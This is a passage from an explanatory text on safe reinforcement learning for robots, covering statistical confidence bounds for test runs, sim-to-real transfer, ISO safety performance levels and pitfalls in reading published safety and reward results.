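SPiDR's caution increased the reward on the real race car but roughly halved it in Han and Feng's test, probably because the two tasks reward risky behaviour differently. The car's fast policies relied on the simulator's lack of realistic tyres, and on the real floor their speed made them miss the goal, so slowing down gave up no reward that the real car could have earned. In the navigation task, driving through a hazard is quicker than going round it, so a robot that avoids hazards reaches fewer goals however accurate the simulator is.

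A safety filter that acts only near a limit can reduce performance very little in ordinary operation. Muraccioli and colleagues had a Kinova arm move back and forth between two points 20 centimetres apart, and the filter didn't measurably change its path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position without the filter, it exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, it kept moving within its limits.

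A uniform margin usually reduces task performance much more than SPiDR's penalty does. In Han and Feng's test, domain randomisation had 3.7 times as much safety cost after transfer as in training. If the increase were always proportional, a designer would have to train with a cost limit of about 2.7 to end up at 10 after transfer, and the robot would be that cautious everywhere. SPiDR's penalty depends on the state, so the robot can still drive fast where the simulators agree.

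Tuning on the real robot recovers some of the lost reward but uses up the margin. Once a team has lowered λ until the measured cost just meets the limit, the policy has as little room for error on the real floor as it originally had in the simulator. If the workshop expects the floor to get more slippery or the night shift to walk different routes, the team should stop lowering λ earlier and accept slower deliveries.

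## How much safety can test runs prove?

The most direct way to find out how often the workshop robot comes too close to someone is to freeze its policy, run it many times and count the violations. Such a test treats the policy as a black box, so the result doesn't depend on how the robot learned, how realistic its simulator was or whether a theorem about its training applies. It guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate is below a certain number, but only under the tested conditions.

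### Counting clean runs

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. A series of n runs then contains no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean series would be very unlikely, so a team that observes one can rule out large values of p. At 95% confidence, it rules out every p that would make the clean series less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the *confidence bound*

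p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If each delivery takes the full 100 seconds, the workshop robot needs this much driving:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 33 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 83 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 8.3 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 83 hours |

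The 95% confidence level accounts for the possibility that a policy passes the test by luck. A policy with a true failure rate above 13.9% has less than a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

Most hardware tests have too few runs to prove much about safety. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands that learn, 89 of which report experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 don't give the number of runs. Among the papers that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common is 10. Even if all 15 runs succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The Go1 tested by As and colleagues walked without falling, but each policy had only ten runs. At the same confidence level, each policy could still fall on about a quarter of its runs.

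Simulated tests can be much longer. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, each vehicle policy with the PS2-RL filter completed 1,000 episodes without a violation, which puts its failure rate below 0.3%.

### When some runs fail

The *Clopper–Pearson* bound extends this reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

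Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. One failure in 20 runs gives a bound of 21.6%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 runs if none fails and 473 if one does.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound as an acceptance test for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. A run fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if the run's total cost exceeds a budget, so a robot can't pass by standing still or by finishing quickly to the detriment of other people. The test accepts a policy only if the 90%-confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

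They trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, then ran 10,000 simulated episodes for every combination of policy and test condition. These are the results for the Point robot's Goal task without added noise, where the cost budget was 100:

| Algorithm | Task not completed | Cost over budget | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
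| TRPO | 0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian passes. PPO and TRPO complete the task every time but go over budget too often, and PPO-Lagrangian fails mainly because it doesn't complete the task. With the Car robot, TRPO-Lagrangian failed on 4.6% of runs, which is below the threshold, but the test rejected it because the bound was 5.1%.

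The certificate depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 100, the robot can spend 100 steps in a hazard on every run and still pass. GS and colleagues recalculated the bounds for TRPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25, the average cost limit they had used in training. On the Goal task with slightly disturbed observations and actions, the mean bound rose from 3.3% to 47.5%. We would expect this from a policy trained to keep only its average cost near 25.

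Bounding an average is harder than bounding a failure rate, because a few extreme runs can change an average a lot. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the lowest and highest possible values. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy averaged a reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed lower bound on its average reward was −278. The bound is so low because the range of possible rewards they assumed was wide, about 20,000 points as implied by their bounds. The policy's average cost was 29, with an upper bound of 44.

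### What the test assumes

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the workshop floor is slippery on one day in ten, and the robot fails half its deliveries on those days and none on other days, so its overall failure rate is 5%. If the team does all 299 test runs on a single day, it has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the rate is below 1%. GS and colleagues avoid this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting position and new noise for every episode. A team with a real robot has to spread its runs over different days, floors and people.

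The robot must also work under the conditions of the test for the results to apply. When GS and colleagues added random noise of up to 10% to the actions of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on the Goal task, its failure rate stayed near 3%. Random noise of 5% on its observations raised the rate to 39%, but an attacker who changed the observations by at most 6% had almost no effect. Passing a test with one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence that the robot can handle another, and a team has to test for the ones it expects.

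A team that tests several policies and keeps the best one can't use the ordinary bound on its failure rate. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy each fail on 6% of runs. Each has a 4.5% chance of completing 50 clean runs, but the chance that at least one does is about 60%. The team would then wrongly report a failure rate below 5.8%. To avoid this error, it can run the chosen policy another 50 times, or divide the permitted 5% chance of a false bound by 20 before testing, which raises the bound for 50 clean runs to 11.3%. GS and colleagues make this kind of correction for the nine noise settings in each of their experiments.

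Extending a test after a failure causes a similar problem. According to GS and colleagues, showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. If a team plans 45 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 77, the policy gets two chances to pass. A policy that fails on exactly 5% of runs would then pass 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

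The bound applies only to the exact policy the team tested. Retraining the robot, even to fix a failure found in testing, produces a new policy with no test runs.

### Testing a policy before it acts

A new policy may fail while being tested on the real robot. But the old policy's recorded runs provide some evidence about the new one if the old policy sometimes chose the same actions. *Importance weighting* uses this evidence by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

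Suppose the old policy sends the workshop robot through the busy aisle on 20% of trips and along the wall on 80%. The new policy would use the aisle on 60% and the wall on 40%. The team multiplies the cost of each recorded aisle trip by 60/20 = 3 and the cost of each wall trip by 40/80 = 0.5. If aisle trips average 10 unsafe steps and wall trips 2, the weighted average is

0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 6.8

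This is the new policy's average cost, and the team has calculated it without running the new policy or modelling the workshop.

A real policy chooses an action at every step, and a run's weight is the product of the weights for each step. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 recorded actions, the run has a weight of about 21,000. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. The old policy must also have some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy never enters the resin corridor, its data can't show whether the corridor is safe.

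Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned this estimate into a deployment test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their method uses the old policy's runs to calculate a confidence bound on a candidate policy's return, and deploys the candidate only if the bound exceeds a threshold. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues extended the test to general constraints and called the resulting methods *Seldonian algorithms*.

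Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out two weaknesses of these methods. The team has to fix the amount of data in advance, and the guarantee covers only one test at a time. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, at least one passes with probability 64%. So a robot that receives regular updates will probably get an unsafe update eventually.

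### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess's own method, published in November 2026, aims to keep the total error limited however many updates the robot receives. They call it Dejavu. It needs a policy that is already working safely on the robot, and it tests each replacement as follows:

1. A simulator trains a candidate, starting from the current policy and with a penalty for moving too far from it. The team then freezes the candidate.
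2. The program weights the costs in the current policy's recorded runs to estimate the candidate's expected discounted cost in the real environment.
3. If the upper confidence bound on this cost is within the limit, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the current policy keeps working and collects more runs, up to a maximum.
4. If the candidate still doesn't pass, the current policy stays, and the program tests the next candidate on the same data before collecting more.

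The confidence bound comes from an imaginary betting game. A gambler starts with one euro and bets on run after run that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. The gambler gains money when a run's weighted cost is low and loses money when it is high. If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the game is at best fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/α euros is at most α. With α = 5%, reaching 20 euros is therefore good evidence that the candidate is safe. Because this guarantee holds throughout the game, the team can check after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

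To cover repeated tests, Dejavu divides a lifetime error budget among them. In the experiments, this budget was 7.5%, with a separate 2.5% for the chance that the first policy wasn't safe. Half the budget is for candidates tested up to the first promotion, a sixth for those from then until the second, a twelfth for the next group and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share carries over to the next group, because a correct promotion uses none of the permitted error. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 90%, no policy the robot ever uses exceeds the cost limit.

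The quality of the simulator doesn't affect this guarantee. A poor simulator produces candidates whose costs are closer to the limit or above it, so they need more data to pass, or never pass. In the Point robot's Goal task, the discounted cost limit was 8 and each test could add at most 1,024 runs. Under these settings, the formulas imply that the first candidate needs an average of at least 525 runs if its cost is 4 and at least 1,050 if its cost is 6.

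The theorem assumes, as any test does, that runs are independent and conditions do not change. It also assumes that the candidate was not trained or chosen using data from the current policy's real runs, and that the importance weights stay below a known maximum. The program cuts off any weights that exceed this maximum, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

Tangri and Calliess measured how much of the weight remained after this step, which should be 100% if the assumption holds. It averaged 98% on one task, 92% on another and 80% on the third, a simulated cheetah with a speed limit. On the cheetah task, their formula allows the estimate to be too low by as much as 20 if the loss is the same at every step, and the cost limit was only 5. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the results on this task, although the penalty for moving away from the current policy presumably keeps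 the real error much smaller.

All three tasks were simulated, and the "real" environment was a second simulator with different settings. For example, the cheetah's motors were 10% to 30% stronger there than in training. Over 20 random seeds, Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on every task and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved on the first policy. CPO, trained directly in the second simulator, earned the most reward but often used policies that exceeded the limit. After Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty for each task, SPiDR was safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

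On the Goal task, Dejavu used an average of 8.65 million steps from the second simulator, equivalent to about ten days of driving for the workshop robot. The robot can make ordinary deliveries under a safe policy during that time, which reduces the burden, but Tangri and Calliess still consider the need for data the main limitation.

Dejavu limits only expected cost, so a policy that passes the Goal test may still enter a hazard on every run.

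### Adding simulated runs

A team can also supplement a few real runs with simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) repeat each real run in simulation with the same object and starting position. They then run many more simulations and correct the average result by the average difference between the paired real and simulated runs. If the simulated workshop robot succeeds on 90% of 1,000 runs, but the simulator overestimated success by 8 percentage points in 60 paired runs, the corrected estimate is 82%.

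The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 60 pairs. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less from run to run than the real results do. If the two vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm that picked up about 120 different objects, using two policies learned from demonstrations. The method treats policies as black boxes, so it would also work for reinforcement learning. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real runs needed by more than 25%, and at 0.59 it reduced the number by more than 20%. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't reduce the number at all. The arm did well from all three starting positions there, and the simulator couldn't predict the small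 differences that remained.

Running more simulations doesn't remove the uncertainty in the correction. With up to 50,000 simulated runs, the confidence interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the pairs of real and simulated runs. This matters most for rare violations. Even if the simulator predicts the outcome correctly in all 60 pairs, the robot could still fail on up to 4.9% of runs where the simulator shows no failure. Simulation can make an estimate of average performance more precise, but it can't replace the 299 real runs needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

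### Failures per hour

Machinery standards require far lower failure rates. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that collaborative robots commonly need PL d. That level covers average rates from one dangerous failure per ten million hours up to, but not including, one per million hours.

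The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The older edition asked for PL d across the board. The new one sets a default for each function, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives some examples:

| Safety function | Default level |
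|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c |
| Protective stop, triggered by a safety device | PL d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second | PL d |

Designers can choose another level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to be a significant hazard usually need only PL b. Since September 2026, manufacturers in the EU have been able to use the standard to show that they meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

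These rates are far lower than a robot team can show by testing. By the 3/n rule, the team needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million hours. That would take 342 years of continuous operation with one robot, or more than three years with 100. At 36 deliveries an hour, the 299 deliveries without a failure that show a failure rate below 1% take 8.3 hours. A 1% failure rate at that pace is 0.36 failures per hour, or 360,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough, since coming within half a metre of someone is much less serious than a protective stop that doesn't work.

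Engineers calculate these rates instead of running whole machines for millions of hours. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which starts from the failure rates of individual components. The rate for a switch that wears out, for example, comes from the number of cycles it lasts. The calculation then accounts for duplicate parts, the share of dangerous failures the system detects, and the chance that one cause disables both duplicates. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

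Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) argues that statistical testing would take an impractical amount of time at the low failure rates such software requires, and that extrapolating from the decline in failures during debugging doesn't avoid the problem. It also rejects combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because tests can't show that the programs fail independently. The same objection applies to a robot with a learned policy and a safety filter. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 runs. They would fail together once in a million runs if their failures were independent, but a slippery floor could make both fail at once.

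Testing one component can prove more about safety than testing the whole robot. Thumm and colleagues use a neural network to predict a person's movements from camera images, and a separate safety layer stops the robot before it can reach any place where the person might be. They measure the network's errors on recorded movements it hasn't seen, then surround the predicted position of each of the person's joints with a sphere large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. This shrinks the space the robot must avoid by a factor of 7.6 compared with assuming that people may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot therefore has to stop less often.

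With 99.999% confidence, they bound the probability of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for PL d. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for certification. The bound applies to people who move like those in the test data and spend only 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's reach. If someone always worked within reach and the risk per minute stayed the same, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 25 times the PL d limit.

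## How should a published claim of safety and success be evaluated?

A reader who can't run the robot and count its failures usually has to rely on a table of each method's average reward and average cost per episode. These averages can all be correct and still give a false idea of how safely the robot does its job.

### What the average cost leaves out

Suppose two workshop robots each have a cost of 10 per delivery because they spend ten steps within half a metre of someone. One comes that close ten times, for a tenth of a second each time, while the other follows right behind a person for a full second.

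Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that one long violation does more harm than several short ones. They add that brief violations at the edge of an unsafe area teach the learner where the edge is. Their measure for the training period, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), takes three steps to calculate:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
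2. Keep the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects.
3. Average the results over a third of the training, or average only the highest tenth of them to concentrate on the worst violations.

In their illustration, two paths with similar total costs have longest series of eight and three unsafe steps.

They also found such differences during training. On the hardest version of a simple two-dimensional task, CPO and WCSAC (which limits the average cost of the worst episodes) were both unsafe on 11% of training steps. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, meaning that WCSAC's longest violations lasted about half an episode. The real difference may be even larger, because CPO's batches had ten episodes and WCSAC's had one, and the highest value from ten episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode.

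EMCC can mislead too. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19, because its policy drove straight through the forbidden area and left it after nine of the episode's 50 steps. Its average cost of 9 was well above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows this behaviour. EMCC also counts steps, not harm, so a one-step collision at full speed barely raises it. A report should therefore give the worst violation in physical units, such as the closest distance or the highest contact force.

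A robot can also look safe because it falls over and ends the episode early. When a simulated hopper learned to run within a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than SAC-LB, another constrained method, but its episodes were also much shorter. On EMCC, a measure that accounts for episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.85 and SAC-LB scored 0.76.

### Safe because it hardly moves

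A robot that stays in the storeroom never gets too close to anyone in the workshop. Few trained policies are this extreme, but some are safe partly because they avoid situations where they could violate a safety limit.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and added a small reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, in this case of safe driving. The bonus seemed to help on the hardest setting of the MetaDrive simulator, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. The share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit, fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, and the average return rose from −653 to −468.

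However, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs. A low return is only an indirect sign that a car made little progress, but we can estimate the effect of these episodes by leaving them out. The share of very costly episodes is then about 27% with the bonus and 33% without it, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6.

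On this task, average return added almost no information to average cost, so it could do little to expose passive cars. The two had a correlation of −0.995 across 36 training runs, including those on the easier settings. Returns of several hundred below zero suggest that the reward already subtracts points for crashes. A parked car would presumably score about zero for both return and cost, beating both methods on both measures. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that lower cost may reflect less movement. The correlation alone can't show this, because cars that drove well would also combine low cost with high return.

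The evidence is clearer on their second task, a simulated race track with seven stages and 200 barriers. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed even the first stage. Across six methods, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.978. PPO without constraints travelled 5.7 units at a cost of 342, while the CLIP-based method travelled 2.3 units at a cost of 16. Four of the methods travelled about equally far but differed in cost by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't explain all of the variation. Even so, Tetteh and Fleming rightly decline to call any of these policies safer when none can do the task.

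Before comparing rewards, a reader should also check that they measure only task performance. In the training logs on this task, one method had a return of 63.9, of which 63.6 was the CLIP bonus.

### How many times did they train it?

Training the same algorithm with a different random seed produces a different policy, so a paper that claims one algorithm is better than another needs several training runs of each.

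Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how many. Their benchmark runs the physics simulation on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times the top speed of Safety-Gymnasium, so they could afford to train eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. They then calculated how precisely a smaller number of runs would have measured the average final reward and cost:

| Training runs | 95% confidence interval, as a share of the average |
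|---|---|
| 2 | ±90% |
| 3 | ±40% |
| 5 | ±22% |

With three runs and an average score of 50, the interval would typically extend from 30 to 70. Going beyond five runs added little precision on most tasks. Even with 20 runs, the hardest tasks had intervals of about ±30%, because training occasionally failed altogether.

A narrow interval from three runs isn't reassuring either. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to agree. Eckel and colleagues used three runs, as is common in this field.

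Tetteh and Fleming measured this noise unusually directly. They trained a second set of cars to test another setting, but the setting never took effect, so the two sets were exact repeats. On the hardest level, the share of episodes with very high cost was 19.4% in one set and 27.6% in the other, and individual policies ranged from 0% to 48%. This 8.2-point difference is two-thirds of the 12.2-point improvement they found for the CLIP bonus. The interval for that improvement, based on ten training runs per method, is 3.2 to 21.8 points.

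More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Testing one policy for ten thousand episodes shows how safe that policy is, but not whether retraining would produce a similar one. A workshop buying a single trained robot needs evidence about that robot's policy, while a researcher choosing an algorithm needs evidence from repeated training runs. Yun and colleagues' filter experiments provide some of both, with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run.

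Settings unrelated to safety can also change how the methods rank. PPO has a clip setting that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a block-pushing task, three of the safe-learning methods went from rewards of 25–34 to about 81 and overtook FOCOPS, the previous leader. Researchers who tune only their own method could easily mistake this effect for a better way of handling constraints.

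The choice of baseline can reverse a result. On the race track, 8.0% of episodes with the CLIP-based method were very costly. That looks safer than one version of PPO-Lagrangian, at 18.3%, but more dangerous than another version, at 2.5%, whose settings were closer to those of the CLIP-based method.

The result also depends on when cost is measured. That second version of PPO-Lagrangian had an average training cost of 20.9 at the last recorded point, below the limit of 25, but averaged 41.4 over the last ten points. Choosing a saved policy by its test results adds the selection error described earlier, so a paper should state which policy was tested and that it was chosen before the test.

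### Can a small robot trial separate two policies?

Suppose one policy succeeds on 60% of runs on a physical robot and another on 70%. The standard formula for the number of runs each policy needs is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 60% and 70%, n is 356.

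With 50 runs per policy, as in the Kuka fruit-picking test described earlier, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 18%. With ten runs per policy, the most common number in the survey of robot hands, the worse policy equals or beats the better one about 40% of the time.

Safety violations are rare, so comparing the violation rates of two policies takes many runs. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per policy. A hardware paper that reports "no significant difference in safety" after 20 runs therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the policies are equally safe.

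### What counts as "safe"?

Most papers call a policy safe if its average cost is within a limit that the researchers choose. A policy that averages 15 unsafe steps per episode counts as safe under the usual limit of 25 but unsafe under a limit of 10.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that learn from recorded data, with three training runs per method and 20 test episodes per run. Following earlier work, it divides a policy's average cost by a limit and calls the policy safe if the result is at most 1. The limit is 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for two other groups of tasks.

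The table marks the method FOCAL as safe on one navigation task, CarGoal2, because its normalised cost over three training runs averages 0.65, below the limit of 1, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, this average and spread mean that two runs must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost of about 1.9. The policy from that third run therefore averaged around 19 unsafe steps per episode, almost twice the limit.

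Policies that can't do the task can also count as safe under this rule. CPQ, an older method, counts as safe on all nine driving tasks, but its average normalised reward is −0.06, where zero is the return of the worst run in the recorded data. On CarButton1, a button-pressing task, the highest reward of any method that counts as safe is FOCAL's −0.01. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the rule measures average cost and not safety at each step.

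Two methods with the same cost limit may stay below it by different margins. With a limit of 25, Tomilin and colleagues found that a Lagrangian version of SAC ended with average costs of 5.4 on a navigation task and 0.4 on a speed-limit task. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the permitted cost on both tasks and earned more reward. The SAC version might have matched that reward with a higher limit.

Researchers can show how reward changes with safety by training each method with several safety limits and plotting reward against measured safety. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The result at 25 alone would not have shown how much a stricter limit reduces the reward.

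Some papers replace the whole curve with one number, such as the ratio of safety gained to reward lost mentioned earlier. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* measures both the gain and the loss as percentage changes relative to a policy without constraints. On one task, two versions of an earlier method both score 1.06, although a designer would hardly regard them as equivalent. One has a reward of 28 and a cost of 178, and the other has a reward of 8 and a cost of 34.

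The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, scores 0.54 on a pushing task. If every policy received 10 extra points per episode, SafeQIL would score about 4.2, even though the robots would behave the same way. Comparing ratios between tasks is therefore meaningless. Even on a single task, the ranking may partly reflect tuning, since the experimenters adjusted SafeQIL and its competitors to improve this trade-off.

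### One outcome for each run

Separate rates for success and violations leave out whether the successful runs were the safe ones. Suppose two policies each make 100 deliveries in the workshop (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, no violation | 76 | 62 |
| Delivered, with a violation | 4 | 18 |
| Not delivered, no violation | 4 | 18 |
| Not delivered, with a violation | 16 | 2 |
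| **All deliveries** | **80** | **80** |
| **All runs with a violation** | **20** | **20** |

Policy A delivers safely on 76% of runs and policy B on 62%, but a typical results table would contain only the last two rows, where the policies look identical.

The two policies also need different fixes. Policy A's violations mostly occur on runs that fail anyway, perhaps because the robot gets stuck in a crowd, so preventing the violations might even increase deliveries. Policy B often delivers on time because it passes too close to people. A safety filter could make many of its 18 unsafe deliveries late, and its success rate might then be closer to 62% than to 80%.

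If a paper gives only the separate rates, a reader can still work out the possible range. With a success rate S and a violation rate V,

max(0, S − V) ≤ rate of safe success ≤ min(S, 1 − V)

For both policies here, the range is 60% to 80%. In the Kuka test, ACS averaged 0.24 collisions per episode, so at most 24% of its episodes had a collision, and its rate of safe success was between 38% and 62%. PPO averaged more than one collision per episode, so its rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 86%. Publishing the four counts would have given the exact rates. The safe reward that Wagner and colleagues report also combines the two measures, but it mixes how often a robot succeeds safely with how much reward it earns.

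The counts need confidence intervals too. Policy A's advantage in safe deliveries is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 27. A hundred runs are just enough to suggest that A is better, but too few to estimate the size of its advantage precisely.

### What else belongs in the report

If the robot learned on hardware, its violations during training are part of the result. Tomilin and colleagues measure these violations as the average amount by which cost exceeds its limit throughout training, divided by that limit. P3O learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the most excess cost on almost every task. When a simulated humanoid had to run within a speed limit, P3O's average excess cost was larger than the cost limit itself. Its final policy met the cost limit, so final results alone would not show these violations.

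Every comparison should include a robot that does nothing and a robot trained without constraints. The first shows how much reward and safety a robot gets without doing the task, and the second shows whether the safety limit restricts anything. On two of the easiest-level tasks in CRAX, ordinary PPO stayed within the limit without any safety method, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works.

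The tests should also include conditions that the robot will face at work but did not face in training. Tetteh and Fleming discovered that their simulator drew every test scenario from the same pool of 10,000 as the training scenarios. They report this and make no claim about new roads. The team should test the workshop robot on a polished floor, with a heavier load and during the night shift, and list each result separately.

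The main results should fit into a sentence that a workshop manager can check, such as "In 600 deliveries over 12 day shifts on dry concrete, one policy, trained in simulation and chosen before the test, delivered on time and stayed at least half a metre from everyone in 89% of runs (at least 86%, with 95% confidence), came closer than that in 1% (at most 2%, with 95% confidence), and at its closest was 38 centimetres from someone for 0.6 seconds."
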